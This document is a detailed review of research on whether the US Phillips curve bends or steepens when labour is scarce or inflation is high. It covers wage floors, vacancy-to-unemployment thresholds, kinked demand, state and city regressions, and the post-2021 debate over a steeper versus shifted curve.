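Whether the curve flattens depends on both slack and inflation. If prices and wages are generally rising by 6 per cent a year, few firms need to cut anyone's pay in cash terms, and wages respond fully to unemployment even in a weak labour market. *Heterogeneous Downward Nominal Wage Rigidity* (Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe, 2024) derives a wage Phillips curve that is relatively steep when inflation is high and relatively flat when it is low, by assuming that productivity and ideas of fair pay differ across types of work. The curve matches the US pattern of the past 40 years well.

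Gagnon and Collins (2019), in *Low Inflation Bends the Phillips Curve*, argued that the US data were equally consistent with two explanations for the flat Phillips curve of the calm decades. Either the slope had fallen about 20 years earlier, or the curve had always been bent and low inflation had kept the economy on its flat part. A linear equation fitted to those 20 years gives nearly the same slope under both explanations, but only the second implies that the slope will rise again when inflation does.

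Wage floors also make the curve depend on the past. Georgiakakis, Hambur and Ryan, in *Digest*, the review from Australia's central bank, point out that wages may still be too high when a recovery begins, so a stronger economy does not immediately raise them. In the example, a group that should have taken a 2 per cent cut is still overpaid by 2 per cent and gets no rise until that excess has gone. Two quarters with the same unemployment gap can therefore have different wage growth, depending on how deep the last slump was.

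### Labour shortages

Benigno and Eggertsson first proposed in *It's Baaack* (2023) that the bend occurs at a specific level of labour market tightness. In their model, prices depend on the wages of new hires, because a firm that wants to produce more has to hire someone. As long as the V/U ratio is below a threshold, new hires accept roughly the going wage, which moves slowly. Above it, firms compete for scarce workers and new hires earn more than existing staff. During the surge, US workers who changed jobs did receive much larger pay rises than those who stayed, although some of them may have moved to jobs that suited them better.

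Leaving out constants and differences in the weight on expected inflation, the curve has two parts:

π(t) = k·x(t) + s·Z(t) + expected inflation, when V/U is below the threshold

π(t) = K·x(t) + S·Z(t) + expected inflation, when V/U is above it

Here x is the logarithm of the V/U ratio, Z is a supply shock, K is larger than k, and S is larger than s. A labour shortage therefore makes inflation more sensitive to both tightness and supply shocks. This makes it hard to divide the surge into demand and supply parts, because the effect of the supply shocks depended on how far demand had already tightened the labour market. Benigno and Eggertsson (2024), in *The Slanted-L Phillips Curve*, describe the same pattern in major industrial economies since 2009, where supply shocks had little effect when unemployment was high.

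William Beveridge suggested in 1944 that the labour market is tight when vacancies outnumber the unemployed, which means a vacancy-to-unemployment (V/U) ratio above 1. Benigno and Eggertsson find that this threshold fits US data well, but they caution that the estimate is imprecise and that the threshold may move over time. The V/U ratio was above 1 in five of the six large US inflation surges since 1913. The exception is the 1970s surge, much of which they attribute to rising expectations. The ratio was also above 1 from January 2018 to February 2020, and no surge followed. A ratio above 1 is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a surge. In their model, however, a ratio slightly above 1 should not add much inflation without a large supply shock.

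Even without a threshold, a Phillips curve that is linear in V/U is steeper in unemployment when unemployment is low. Suppose the vacancy rate multiplied by the unemployment rate is always 16, so both are 4 per cent when the labour market is balanced. A fall in unemployment from 8 to 7 per cent raises V/U from 0.25 to 0.33, while a fall from 4 to 3 per cent raises it from 1 to 1.78. The relation between vacancies and unemployment can also shift. In May 2021, US unemployment was about 5.75 per cent, well above its pre-pandemic level, but V/U was already above 1.

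Australia's central bank includes such a bend in its forecasting equation by replacing the unemployment gap with (U − U*)/U. With a natural rate (U*) of 4 per cent, a fall in unemployment from 4 to 3 per cent has six times the effect on inflation of a fall from 9 to 8 per cent. Georgiakakis and colleagues acknowledge that the equation does not allow for changes in how often firms reprice and only partly allows for shortages of inputs other than labour. Such shortages can also bend the curve, because a firm that cannot get more parts can only respond to extra demand by raising its price.

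### Kinked demand

The next explanation concerns customers. Harding, Lindé and Trabandt (2023), in *Understanding Post-COVID Inflation Dynamics*, assume that a firm loses many customers when it charges more than its competitors but gains few when it charges less. They illustrate this with a firm that sells

y = a − p^b

units at price p, where a = 3 and b = 100. If producing one unit costs 0.9, the most profitable price is about 0.988. Solving their pricing condition for other costs gives the following:

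| Change in cost | Change in the most profitable price |
|---|---|
| −10% | −0.6% |
| +5% | +0.5% |
| +10% | +1.5% |

When costs fall, the firm mostly keeps the higher margin, because a price cut would attract few extra customers. When costs rise, the margin shrinks, and the firm raises its price even though it loses sales. Doubling the cost increase from 5 to 10 per cent almost triples the price rise.

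Kinked demand also explains how the curve can be flat in normal times even though firms change prices fairly often. Harding and colleagues assume that a third of firms reprice each quarter, which would give a slope of about 0.17 in Calvo's formula. The kink makes the slope about 23 times smaller, because a repricing firm does not want to move far from its competitors' prices. Many modellers replace a model's equations with straight-line approximations around normal conditions, which in this case removes the bend and applies the flat slope everywhere. Forecasts from the approximated model can therefore miss a surge in inflation even if the underlying theory is right.

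In simulations of Harding and colleagues' full model, each extra point of initial inflation adds between 0.2 and 0.26 points to the effect of a standard cost shock on inflation over the next year. They find that the initial level of inflation predicts the size of the effect more reliably than strong demand does. Even when inflation starts at 8 per cent in each case, the same shock can add about 0.5 points or more than 2, and it tends to add more when inflation is already rising. In the linear version of the model, the shock always adds 0.55 points.

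### Attention to inflation

When inflation is low, households have little reason to follow it. *Why central banks cannot always “look through” supply shocks* (Bank of Finland Bulletin, 2026) reports that euro-area households' expectations rose sharply once inflation exceeded about 5 per cent, while professional forecasters' expectations stayed close to 2 per cent. Firms also began to reprice more often when inflation reached 5 to 6 per cent. These changes reinforce each other because firms that expect higher inflation set higher prices, and higher inflation attracts more attention.

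Higher expectations shift the Phillips curve without changing its slope, but if expectations respond to inflation only above a threshold, shocks have a larger effect above it. Suppose each extra point of inflation above 5 per cent raises expected inflation by 0.6 points, and each point of expected inflation adds 0.5 points to actual inflation. A shock that would add 1 point with fixed expectations then adds 1 / (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or about 1.4 points. A forecaster who measures expectations with professional forecasts will miss this response and is likely to attribute the extra 0.4 points to a steeper slope.

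### Large downward shocks

All these mechanisms predict that a large rise in costs will raise inflation at least as much when inflation is already high and labour is scarce as it would otherwise. Their predictions differ much more for a large fall in costs or demand when inflation starts out low.

| Mechanism | What makes the curve steeper | Effect of a large downward shock from low inflation |
|---|---|---|
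| Menu costs | A large shock in either direction | Many firms cut prices and inflation falls fast |
| Repricing that rises with inflation | High inflation | Fewer firms reprice as inflation nears zero, so it falls less |
| Wage floors | High inflation or low slack | Wages barely fall |
| Labour shortage | V/U above about 1 | Inflation falls a little |
| Kinked demand | High inflation, especially if rising | Firms make small price cuts |
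| Attention | Inflation above about 5 per cent | Expectations hardly react |

The two repricing models differ because prices generally rise. With 4 per cent inflation, a price that is a year old is about 4 per cent too low. A 4 per cent fall in costs removes the reason to change it, so fewer firms reprice. This happens in the model of Blanco and colleagues after a large monetary tightening that brings inflation from 4 per cent to nearly zero. But if costs fall by 20 per cent, the old price is about 16 per cent too high. In the model of Cavallo and colleagues, many firms then cut their prices. They respond less strongly than to an equal cost increase, because charging too much reduces a firm's profit less than charging too little, but prices still fall faster than in Calvo's model.

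The small fall in US core inflation in 2008–2009 is only weak evidence against menu costs. Demand collapsed, but if firms could not easily cut wages, their costs may have fallen too little to make changing prices worthwhile. Wage rigidity weakens the effect of slack on firms' costs, so it can hide the role of menu costs in how prices respond to those costs. A collapse in input costs would be a better test. Energy prices fell rapidly from late 2022, but inflation was still high and the labour market still tight, so a strong response would be expected under most of the other mechanisms too.

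Models in which the curve was steep in 2022 still give different estimates of how much output would have to fall to lower inflation. In the model of Blanco and colleagues, lowering inflation by 1 percentage point over a year at the peak would have reduced output by about 0.6 per cent. In the kinked-demand model of Harding and colleagues, monetary policy in early 2022 could lower inflation by 0.1 percentage points only by reducing output by more than 1 per cent. Unemployment rose by only half a point during the actual disinflation, which looks closer to the first estimate, but easing supply problems also helped lower inflation.

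The triggers also give different amounts of warning. The V/U ratio rose above 1 in May 2021, when the latest annual core CPI inflation rate was still about 3 per cent. An inflation threshold of 5 or 6 per cent is easy to observe, but the forecast has already failed by the time inflation crosses it, so the threshold is more useful for judging how long a surge will last and how strongly the next shock will affect prices. The size of a cost shock can matter from the first month, but forecasters can use it in advance only if they predicted the shock.

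Past surges do not show which trigger to use. In early 2022 the United States had a V/U ratio of about 2, high and rising inflation, and large cost increases, so the steeper curve in a regression could be attributed to any of them. Data from the 1970s help distinguish the V/U ratio from the other two, but they are half a century old. The choice still affects current forecasts. PCE inflation of 3.8 per cent in October 2026 was below the range in which euro-area firms and households changed their behaviour, so a forecaster who uses the level of inflation as the trigger would keep a fairly flat curve. A forecaster who uses costs would first check how much oil at $125 a barrel had added to firms' costs, and might already use a steeper curve.

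## Estimated slopes before 2020: flattening, breaks and downturns

Before the pandemic, the usual evidence for a flatter US Phillips curve came from comparing decades. Hazell, Herreño and colleagues (2021), in *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, reproduce one such comparison by Stock and Watson. It uses the accelerationist form:

change in inflation over the year = −b·(unemployment gap) + error

The estimate of b is 0.67 for 1960–1983, so an extra point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.67 points within a year. The estimate is 0.03 for 2000 to early 2019.

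The change became hard to ignore after the 2008–2009 recession. Unemployment averaged more than 9 per cent in 2009–2011, roughly 4 points above the natural rate. At the 1960–1983 slope, a gap that large would have lowered inflation by 2.7 points a year, or 8 points in three years, and prices would have been falling fast by 2011. Instead, core inflation fell by a point or two and then recovered. Economists called the shortfall the missing disinflation. They also had to explain a missing reinflation in the late 1990s and the late 2010s, when very low unemployment raised inflation only slightly.

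One explanation is that the curve had become permanently flatter. Another is that its slope had always been modest, and that inflation fell so far in the early 1980s because people came to expect lower inflation. Long-run expectations then became anchored, meaning they stopped moving with current inflation. A third explanation is that the curve is flat in slumps, when wages and prices are slow to fall, and steeper in booms.

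| Explanation | Slope in the early 1980s | Effect of slack in 2009–2011 | Inflation when labour is very scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter curve | Steep | Almost none | Hardly rises |
| Anchored expectations | Modest | Inflation somewhat below a fixed trend | Rises modestly while expectations hold |
| Flat in slumps | Steep, because inflation was high | Small | Rises quickly |

These explanations imply similar inflation forecasts when unemployment is near normal. Gagnon and Collins pointed out in 2019 that forecasts from a permanently flat Phillips curve and a bent one were about to diverge.

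In 2019, Ashley and Verbrugge proposed a variant in which the direction of unemployment matters as well as its level. In their estimates, inflation falls sharply while unemployment is rising fast, is unrelated to the unemployment gap while unemployment is falling, and responds to the gap again once unemployment drops below the natural rate. This fits 2009–2011 fairly well, since inflation stopped falling long before unemployment returned to normal. Their revised paper, *Finding a Stable Phillips Curve Relationship* (2020), attributes the pattern to a difference between persistent and short-lived movements in the gap. It reports stable coefficients and accurate forecasts through the recession, but these are conditional forecasts, which take the path of unemployment as known.

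### Why national data can exaggerate the flattening

Hazell and colleagues start from a Phillips curve in which inflation depends on what people expect it to be next quarter:

π(t) = δ·E[π(t+1)] − κ·[U(t) − U*] + v(t)

Here δ is the discount factor, v is a supply shock and κ is the slope on unemployment, written as a positive number. Expected inflation next quarter depends in turn on unemployment next quarter and on expected inflation the quarter after, and so on. If the unemployment gap shrinks to a fraction ρ of its size each quarter, adding up all these effects gives

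π(t) = π∞(t) − ψ·[U(t) − U*] + supply shocks, where ψ = κ/(1 − δρ)

and π∞ is expected inflation in the long run. The slope ψ is much larger than κ because it includes the effect of the unemployment that people expect in later quarters. With δ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.9, it is about nine times as large. Studies that estimate ψ therefore seem to find a steeper curve than studies that estimate κ, even if they agree about the economy.

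Unemployment rose by about 5 points between 1979 and 1982. Between 1981 and 1986, core CPI inflation fell from 10 to 4 per cent, and long-run inflation expectations, which again move inflation one for one, fell from about 8 to 4 per cent. Ignoring expectations and attributing the whole 6-point fall in inflation to the rise in unemployment gives a slope of 1.2. If expectations account for 4 of the 6 points, the slope is at most 0.4.

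A modeller can add survey expectations to the equation, but the results depend heavily on the choice of survey, inflation measure and sample. Hazell and colleagues cite a 2014 review by Mavroeidis, Plagborg-Møller and Stock, who tried many reasonable combinations on national data and found slopes scattered widely around zero.

Shifting expectations make the curve look too steep in the early 1980s. Good monetary policy can make it look too flat afterwards, as McLeay and Tenreyro argued in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve* (2019). Let g be inflation minus the central bank's target, x tightness and s a supply shock, so that

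g = k·x + s

Suppose the central bank can set x exactly, and wants to keep both inflation near its target and the economy near normal. It minimizes g² + λ·x², where λ is the importance it gives to the economy. Setting the derivative to zero gives k·g + λ·x = 0, or

g = −(λ/k)·x

The central bank has removed every demand shock, leaving only supply shocks. When a supply shock raises inflation, the bank slows the economy, but not enough to reverse the whole increase. High inflation therefore coincides with slack, and a regression of inflation on tightness gives a negative slope even though k is positive.

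No central bank has that much control. If a demand shock d gets through, tightness is x = d − k·s/(k² + λ). With k = 0.5 and λ = 0.25, this becomes x = d − s, and inflation is g = 0.5·d + 0.5·s. If the two shocks are unrelated, least squares gives a slope of

0.5·[V(d) − V(s)] / [V(d) + V(s)]

where V is the variance of each shock. The true slope is 0.5 in every row of the table.

| Variance of remaining demand shocks, relative to supply shocks | Estimated slope |
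|---|---|
| 9 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −0.50 |

As a central bank gets better at offsetting demand shocks, the estimated slope becomes flatter, moving down the table. The Phillips curve then seems to disappear because the bank is successfully using it to control inflation. Controlling for supply shocks with measures such as import and energy prices reduces this problem only as far as those measures capture the shocks that the central bank responded to.

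### Evidence from US states

Data from several regions of one country help with both problems. Nakamura (2022), who worked on the state study, gives the example of a recession in Texas but not in Illinois. The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for both, so it cannot offset a slump confined to Texas. The two states also share a long-run monetary policy, so a change in π∞ affects both equally and cancels out when a modeller subtracts one state's inflation from the other's. The remaining difference in inflation reflects the difference in unemployment, plus any supply shock that hit only one state.

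With data on many states, the modeller gives each quarter its own intercept, called a time effect, which absorbs whatever all states had in common in that quarter. An intercept for each state, called a state effect, absorbs lasting differences between states.

No official price indexes existed for states, so Hazell and colleagues built them for 1978–2018 from the individual prices that the government collects for the CPI. They used only non-tradeable items, such as restaurant meals, because many tradeable goods have a single national price, which does not respond to unemployment in one state even if the national Phillips curve is steep.

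Their estimates of ψ show how much annual inflation falls when unemployment a year earlier was 1 point higher. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Variation used | 1978–1990 | 1991–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Over time and between states | 0.449 (0.063) | 0.009 (0.025) |
| Between states only | 0.198 (0.113) | 0.090 (0.057) |
| Between states, from demand for tradeable goods | 0.422 (0.232) | 0.332 (0.157) |

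The slope falls by a factor of 50 without time effects and by about half with them. The estimates in the last row use only the part of unemployment that comes from national demand for what each state produces. An oil boom, for instance, raises demand for restaurant meals in Texas for reasons unrelated to the cost of running a restaurant. The slopes in the last row are larger because such demand changes last longer, which raises ψ. The corresponding values of κ are almost the same as in the row above, about 0.011 before 1990 and 0.005 after.

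Estimates from a long sample can understate a slope as well as exaggerate it. Pooling the whole period without time effects gives a slope of only 0.017, although the slope was 0.449 in the first part of the period. Inflation and unemployment were both higher in the 1980s than in later decades, so comparisons between decades pull the estimate toward zero.

Hazell and colleagues describe the flattening in their state-level estimates as modest and note that it is not statistically significant, but these estimates are too imprecise to show that it was small. If the two subsamples are independent, the fall from 0.198 to 0.090 has a standard error of about 0.13, and a 95 per cent interval runs from a rise of 0.14 to a fall of 0.36. The interval excludes a fall as large as the one in the first row of the table, but not a fall from 0.2 to zero.

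To compare their results with national inflation, Hazell and colleagues add rents, which make up 42 per cent of core CPI and respond about four times as strongly to unemployment. In the combined curve, each percentage point of unemployment above the natural rate lowers core inflation by 0.34 points relative to long-run expectations. A 4-point gap therefore lowers inflation by about 1.4 points, and they find essentially no missing disinflation after 2008. For the early 1980s, a slightly higher slope implies that the 5-point rise in unemployment lowered inflation by only about 2 points.

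That last figure is less certain than the others. Rents account for most of the combined slope, and the rent estimate comes from 2001–2017. If rents responded more strongly in 1980, unemployment had a larger effect on inflation than the figure implies. Inflation in the early 1980s was also far higher than the curve implies, even after allowing for expectations, and Hazell and colleagues suspect that the oil shocks were the cause.

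### When the slope changed

Smith, Timmermann and Wright (2023), in *Breaks in the Phillips Curve*, estimate the number and dates of breaks from the data rather than choosing a split date such as 1990. In their model, the slope, the persistence of inflation and the size of the errors can all change at a break but are constant between breaks. The model starts from the assumption that breaks come about every 20 years, which makes it less likely to treat short-lived changes as breaks. Estimating many price series together makes the dates more precise, because a break that affects all the series is easier to detect than a break in only one.

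For 16 industry components of the PCE price index, the model found two breaks, around 1972 and in 2001, with almost no uncertainty about either. The slopes below show how much annualized quarterly inflation changes with the national unemployment gap. No slope in the last column is statistically different from zero.

| Prices | 1959–1972 | 1972–2001 | 2001–2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 components | −0.51 | −0.87 | Near zero |
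| Without food and energy | −0.35 | −0.53 | 0.09 |
| Goods | −0.62 | −1.16 | 0.57 |
| Services | −0.35 | −0.59 | −0.02 |

The data run to the third quarter of 2022, so they include most of the surge, but the estimates show no break around the pandemic. Smith and colleagues connect the steepening around 1972 with contracts that raised wages automatically with prices, and the flattening in 2001 with China's entry into the World Trade Organization. Import competition would explain why the slope for goods changed most.

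A single slope fitted to all 63 years is −0.24. The average of the three regimes' slopes, weighted by length, would be about −0.5 if the last slope is zero. The full-sample estimate is closer to the last regime's slope than this average is, probably because unemployment gaps were very large in the aftermath of 2008 and in the spring of 2020, which gave those observations high leverage.

The industry estimates cannot settle the dispute with Hazell and colleagues. The national unemployment gap is the same for every industry, so time effects would absorb it, and Smith and colleagues had to leave them out. They control for expected inflation over the next year instead, but their equation is still open to both distortions in national data. When they applied the model to 22 metropolitan areas from 1980 to 2022, where time effects are possible, they still found a break around 2000. The evidence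 of flattening was weaker, as one would expect if part of the apparent flattening came from expectations and policy.

Part of the flattening may still be real, because the slope flattened considerably more in metropolitan areas with above-median exposure to Chinese imports. A national change in expectations would not easily produce that difference.

For the European Union, the estimates show a single flattening, in 2004, which was largest in the poorer and mostly eastern member countries. Time effects control for changes in expected inflation less well there than in US data. Many of these countries had their own central banks, so a fall in expected inflation in one country does not cancel out in comparisons with others. Their steep early slopes could therefore reflect falling expected inflation, as in the United States in the early 1980s but on a smaller scale.

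### Cities with very low unemployment

National data contain little information about very tight labour markets because the United States had had almost none since the late 1960s, but individual cities had them more often. Babb and Detmeister (2017), in *Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve for the United States*, used annual core CPI inflation and unemployment in 23 metropolitan areas from 1985 to 2016, a total of 736 observations. They related inflation to its value a year earlier and to unemployment, with city and year effects, and let the slope on unemployment change at a threshold unemployment rate.

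Babb and Detmeister's model fits best when the slope changes at an unemployment rate of 5 per cent. An extra percentage point of unemployment lowers inflation by 0.18 points above that rate and by 0.45 points below it, compared with 0.23 in a linear version. For 1998–2016, the best-fitting rate is 4.2 per cent, with slopes of 0.17 above and 0.57 below. Babb and Detmeister did not adjust their standard errors for having searched for the best-fitting rate, which makes the result look more certain than it is. However, the slope was steeper at low unemployment wherever they put the dividing line, and in 18 of the 23 cities when they estimated each one separately for 1998–2016.

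When the same equation was estimated on 32 years of national data, the curve bent in the wrong direction, with a slope of almost zero below 5.1 per cent unemployment, and the bend was not statistically significant. This may help explain why earlier researchers disagreed. Murphy, in *Metro Level Evidence on the Convexity of the U.S. Phillips Curve*, observes that most studies find a bent curve for wages but few find one for prices. Smith and colleagues also found a steeper curve in metropolitan areas with low unemployment, and calculated that ignoring the break around 2000 understates the extra steepness in recent years.

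The bend made little difference to forecasts. With unemployment at 4.5 per cent, Babb and Detmeister's linear equation forecast core CPI inflation of 2.4 per cent for 2017, and their bent equation forecast 2.3 per cent. They suggest that the difference comes from the recession, when unemployment reached 10 per cent while inflation stayed well above zero. A linear equation can fit those observations only with a higher underlying inflation rate, which raises its forecasts at every level of unemployment. A bent equation can fit them with a flat section of the curve instead.

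Their coefficients also imply that the bend would have added little to inflation in the labour market that followed. If unemployment stays at 3.5 per cent long enough for lagged inflation to adjust, the bent equation for 1998–2016 puts inflation only about 0.3 percentage points above the linear one. At 3 per cent unemployment, the difference is about 0.6 points. Even a forecaster who fully accepted the evidence for a bend would therefore have expected much lower inflation than occurred in 2021.

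### Phillips curve forecasts in downturns

If the slope matters most when the economy is far from normal, Phillips curve forecasts should do best then. Stock and Watson found some support for this in their survey. Phillips curve forecasts were better than a good forecast based on inflation alone in some periods and worse in others, and they tended to do better when unemployment was more than about 1.5 percentage points from the natural rate. NBER's *Inflation Forecasting*, a 2012 summary of their research, reports that the gains came during recessions and their aftermath.

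Dotsey, Fujita and Stark (2018), in *Do Phillips Curves Conditionally Help to Forecast Inflation?*, tested the idea more formally. Let D(t) be the squared error of the Phillips curve forecast minus that of a forecast based on inflation alone. The usual comparison asks whether D is zero on average. Their method, from Giacomini and White, also asks whether something the forecaster already knew, such as the state of the economy z, predicts D:

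D(t+h) = a + c·z(t) + e(t+h)

If it does, a forecaster can use the Phillips curve when a + c·z is negative and ignore it otherwise.

Phillips curve forecasts were usually worse on average and, with some exceptions, also worse after accounting for the state of the economy. The Phillips curve improved forecasts only when the economy was weak, and it made them worse when the economy was strong. Even these gains vanished after 1984. An earlier version of the paper, from 2015, was somewhat more favourable and emphasized that the conditional gains were sometimes statistically significant. Stark told MNI, a financial news service, that inflation itself might be a better predictor, even in "just the simple naive forecast".

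Even when the gap is large, a Phillips curve improves an inflation forecast only if its estimated slope is close enough to the true one. Suppose the true slope is b, the estimate is B, and the gap is x. Leaving slack out of the forecast adds b²·x² to the squared error, and including it adds (B − b)²·x². Including slack therefore helps only if B is between zero and 2b, and both the gain and the loss grow with the square of the gap. If b is 0.2 and the gap is 4 points, leaving slack out adds 0.64. Including it adds 0.16 if the estimate is 0.3, but 2.56 if the estimate is 0.6.

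Forecasters in the late 1980s and 1990s used samples made up largely of data from the 1970s and the Volcker disinflation, so their estimates could easily have been more than twice the slope that applied. This would partly explain why the gains disappeared after 1984. It also suggests that downweighting the 1970s and early 1980s would have improved the forecasts for 2009–2011.

The poor forecasts in strong economies fit less well with the city data. If the curve is steeper when labour is scarce, a linear equation should forecast too little inflation in a boom, but in the late 1990s such equations forecast too much. One possible reason is that the natural rate had fallen, so the labour market was less tight than forecasters thought. Another is that national unemployment fell only to about 4 per cent in that boom, barely reaching the steep part of the curve that Babb and Detmeister later estimated.

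## Estimated slopes since 2021: a steeper curve or a shifted one

Before 2020, the best evidence that the US Phillips curve bends came from individual cities, and the bend was modest. National data contained almost no quarters with a very tight labour market until the inflation surge. In early 2022 there were about two vacancies for every unemployed person, and core CPI inflation peaked above 6 per cent. Some economists conclude the curve becomes much steeper when labour is scarce. Others think its slope hardly changed, and that supply shocks and higher expected inflation moved the whole curve up.

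### How a shift can look like a bend

Peneva and colleagues point out that a large upward shift at low unemployment looks like a bend in a plain scatterplot. In the eight invented quarters below, for example, the true slope is −0.2 throughout, but a supply shock also raises inflation in the last three.

| Quarter | Unemployment (%) | Inflation without the shock (%) | Supply shock (points) | Actual inflation (%) |
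|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 1.9 | 1 | 2.9 |
| 7 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 5.0 |
| 8 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4 | 6.1 |

A line through the four quarters with unemployment of 5 per cent or more has a slope of −0.2, while a line through the other four has a slope of −3.2. Someone who plots only unemployment and inflation would conclude that the curve is 16 times as steep below 5 per cent.

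The second line is steeper only because the shock grew while unemployment was falling. That could easily happen after a lockdown, when reopening creates jobs and strains supply chains at the same time. If the shock had been 3 points in all three quarters, the second line would have been higher than the first but no steeper.

A modeller who can measure the shock can subtract it and recover the slope of −0.2. If the data allow the modeller to remove only half of each shock, the estimated slope below 5 per cent is still −1.7. Controls are usually partial. Benigno and Eggertsson control for import prices and for food and energy, but Peneva and colleagues think that other supply disturbances probably affected inflation too. They also object that Schmitt-Grohé and Uribe's model of wage floors omits supply shocks in product markets and has very large errors at low unemployment.

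### A threshold at one vacancy per unemployed person

Benigno and Eggertsson make the best-known case for a steeper curve. Slightly simplified, the two parts of their curve fit into a single equation:

π(t) = b·x(t) + B·D(t)·x(t) + s·Z(t) + S·D(t)·Z(t) + a·(expected inflation) + e(t)

Here π is quarterly core CPI inflation at an annual rate. As before, x is the logarithm of the V/U ratio and Z is the supply shock. D equals 1 when V/U is above 1 and 0 otherwise, so B is the extra slope in a very tight labour market.

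Beaudry, Hou and Portier (2025), in *On the Fragility of the Nonlinear Phillips Curve View of Recent Inflation*, estimated versions of this equation on 144 quarters from 1988 to 2023. When they use the Cleveland Fed's measure of expected inflation, which relies on professional forecasts and financial markets, b is 0.08 and B is 4.05. At these values, a rise in V/U from 0.5 to 1 adds less than 0.1 percentage points to inflation, while a rise from 1 to 2 adds 2.9 points. Supply shocks, too, have a noticeable effect only above the threshold.

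Benigno and Eggertsson attribute roughly two-thirds of the surge to demand and one-third to supply. They regard the mild disinflation that followed as further support for their curve. They calculate that, with the slope Hazell and colleagues estimated from state data, lowering inflation by 4.2 points would have required unemployment to rise by 12.2 points. The steep part of their own curve implies a far smaller rise, and in 2023 they predicted a soft landing.

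However, the soft landing does not settle the dispute, because inflation also falls without much extra unemployment when a supply shock fades and the curve shifts back down. In July 2022, the Federal Reserve Board's staff attributed most of the surge in inflation to a shift and forecast almost exactly this outcome.

*Nonlinearities in the Phillips Curve in the Post-Pandemic Era* (2026) finds a smaller bend, using data up to the end of 2025 and controlling for oil shocks and expectations. The US slope more than doubles once unemployment is more than 0.61 percentage points below the natural rate. The euro area threshold is close to zero. The paper concludes that disinflation is costlier in a tight labour market, but a steeper curve implies the opposite, since each additional point of unemployment then lowers inflation by more.

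### Household expectations in place of a bend

Beaudry and colleagues then replaced the Cleveland Fed's measure of expected inflation in the national equation with the median household forecast from the Michigan survey. With only that change, the bend in the curve disappeared. They found the same pattern in data on 19 metropolitan areas since 2000, which also allowed them to include time effects.

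| Data | Control for expectations and common shocks | Slope when V/U is below 1 | Extra slope when V/U is above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National, 1988–2023 | Cleveland Fed expectations | 0.08 (0.17) | 4.05 (0.65) |
| National, 1988–2023 | Household expectations | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.01 (0.84) |
| Cities, 2000–2024 | None | 1.19 (0.15) | 2.86 (0.46) |
| Cities, 2000–2024 | Time effects | 1.61 (0.33) | −0.43 (0.59) |
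| Cities, 2013–2024 | None | 1.86 (0.34) | 2.09 (0.63) |
| Cities, 2013–2024 | Local household expectations | 1.85 (0.31) | −0.30 (0.63) |

In the version with household expectations, a rise in V/U from 1 to 2 directly adds only 0.5 points to inflation. Most of the surge comes from expected inflation, which passes into actual inflation almost one for one. Household expectations rose sharply after 2020 and professional forecasts did not, so an equation with professional forecasts leaves more of the inflation to be explained by other variables, such as V/U, which was high at the time.

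In *Comment on "The Dominant Role of Expectations and Broad-Based Supply Shocks"* (2024), Hazell, who also worked on the state study, put an earlier paper by Beaudry and colleagues to a stricter test. He estimated a straight Phillips curve on data from 1984 to mid-2020, then put in the later values of unemployment, energy prices and household expectations. The curve was flat, but its predictions closely matched inflation during the surge. When he replaced the household survey with professional forecasts, market-based expectations or past inflation, the predictions for 2021 were about 2 percentage points too low.

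Hazell estimated his coefficients before the surge, so they cannot have been tuned to it. The choice of expectations series could have been, since he and Beaudry and colleagues both knew which one had worked. Hazell replies that household expectations performed better even before the pandemic, for example in explaining the missing disinflation after 2008. He adds that most firms do not employ professional forecasters, so their managers probably think more like households. The test also takes the rise in expectations as known, so it explains the surge without showing that anyone could have forecast it.

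A bigger problem is that household expectations respond to inflation. Suppose the curve is steep, and a labour shortage pushes up prices and leads households to expect further increases. If the equation includes their expectations, those expectations absorb part of the effect of the shortage, and the curve looks flatter than it is. Between 2018 and 2023, household expectations in the Michigan survey typically differed from headline inflation by 1.3 points, while professionals' expectations differed by nearly 3 points. The household series is useful for explaining inflation because it follows inflation so closely, but this also makes it suspect as a control.

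The household version does not fit best over the whole period either. In the simplest equations, it explains 48 per cent of the variation in inflation since 1988, while the version with a bend and Cleveland Fed expectations explains 60 per cent. But the bend also depends on other choices. When Beaudry and colleagues added the previous quarter's inflation and let the intercept change at the threshold, the extra slope fell from about 4 to 1.26, with a standard error of 0.94.

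Demand could also have contributed to the surge even if the curve is flat. Hazell notes that two US stimulus packages in late 2020 and early 2021 were worth 13 per cent of annual GDP. If each dollar of stimulus eventually raised output by two dollars, and each percentage point of output adds 0.08 points to inflation, the packages raised inflation by about 2 points. Chodorow-Reich (2024) accepts that supply shocks can move expectations but is less convinced that supply shocks and expectations together were the dominant cause of the surge.

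Ball, Leigh and Mishra combined both ideas in *Understanding US Inflation during the COVID-19 Era* (2022). They used V/U, included a measure of supply disruptions and allowed for nonlinear effects. Hazell lists them among those who argue for a steeper curve, but according to Peneva and colleagues, the nonlinear terms do not improve the model's fit. That would be expected if the supply measure had already explained the shift. However, energy and used-car prices account for 95 per cent of the variation in that measure, so it may partly explain inflation with some of inflation's own components.

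### Comparisons between cities

City data can separate a bend in the Phillips curve from a national shift without any measure of expectations. In the last of the invented quarters, national unemployment is 3.5 per cent. Suppose it is 3 per cent in one city and 4 per cent in another, with the same supply shock in both. If the curve has only shifted, inflation differs between the two cities by 0.2 points. If the slope is −3.2 below 5 per cent unemployment, inflation differs by 3.2 points. A regression with time effects makes this comparison across all cities at once.

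In Beaudry and colleagues' data, adding time effects changes the extra slope from 2.86 to −0.43. The 95 per cent interval with them runs from about −1.6 to 0.7, which excludes a bend close to the size of the one in national data. When they used only the part of tightness that came from national demand for each city's industries, the estimates became very imprecise, but the bend again appeared only without time effects.

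Gitti found a bend in the Phillips curve using similar city data. The RBA's review attributes the disagreement to her use of quarterly time effects with monthly data, which doesn't remove month-to-month movements common to all cities. Beaudry and colleagues report that their result also holds in monthly data.

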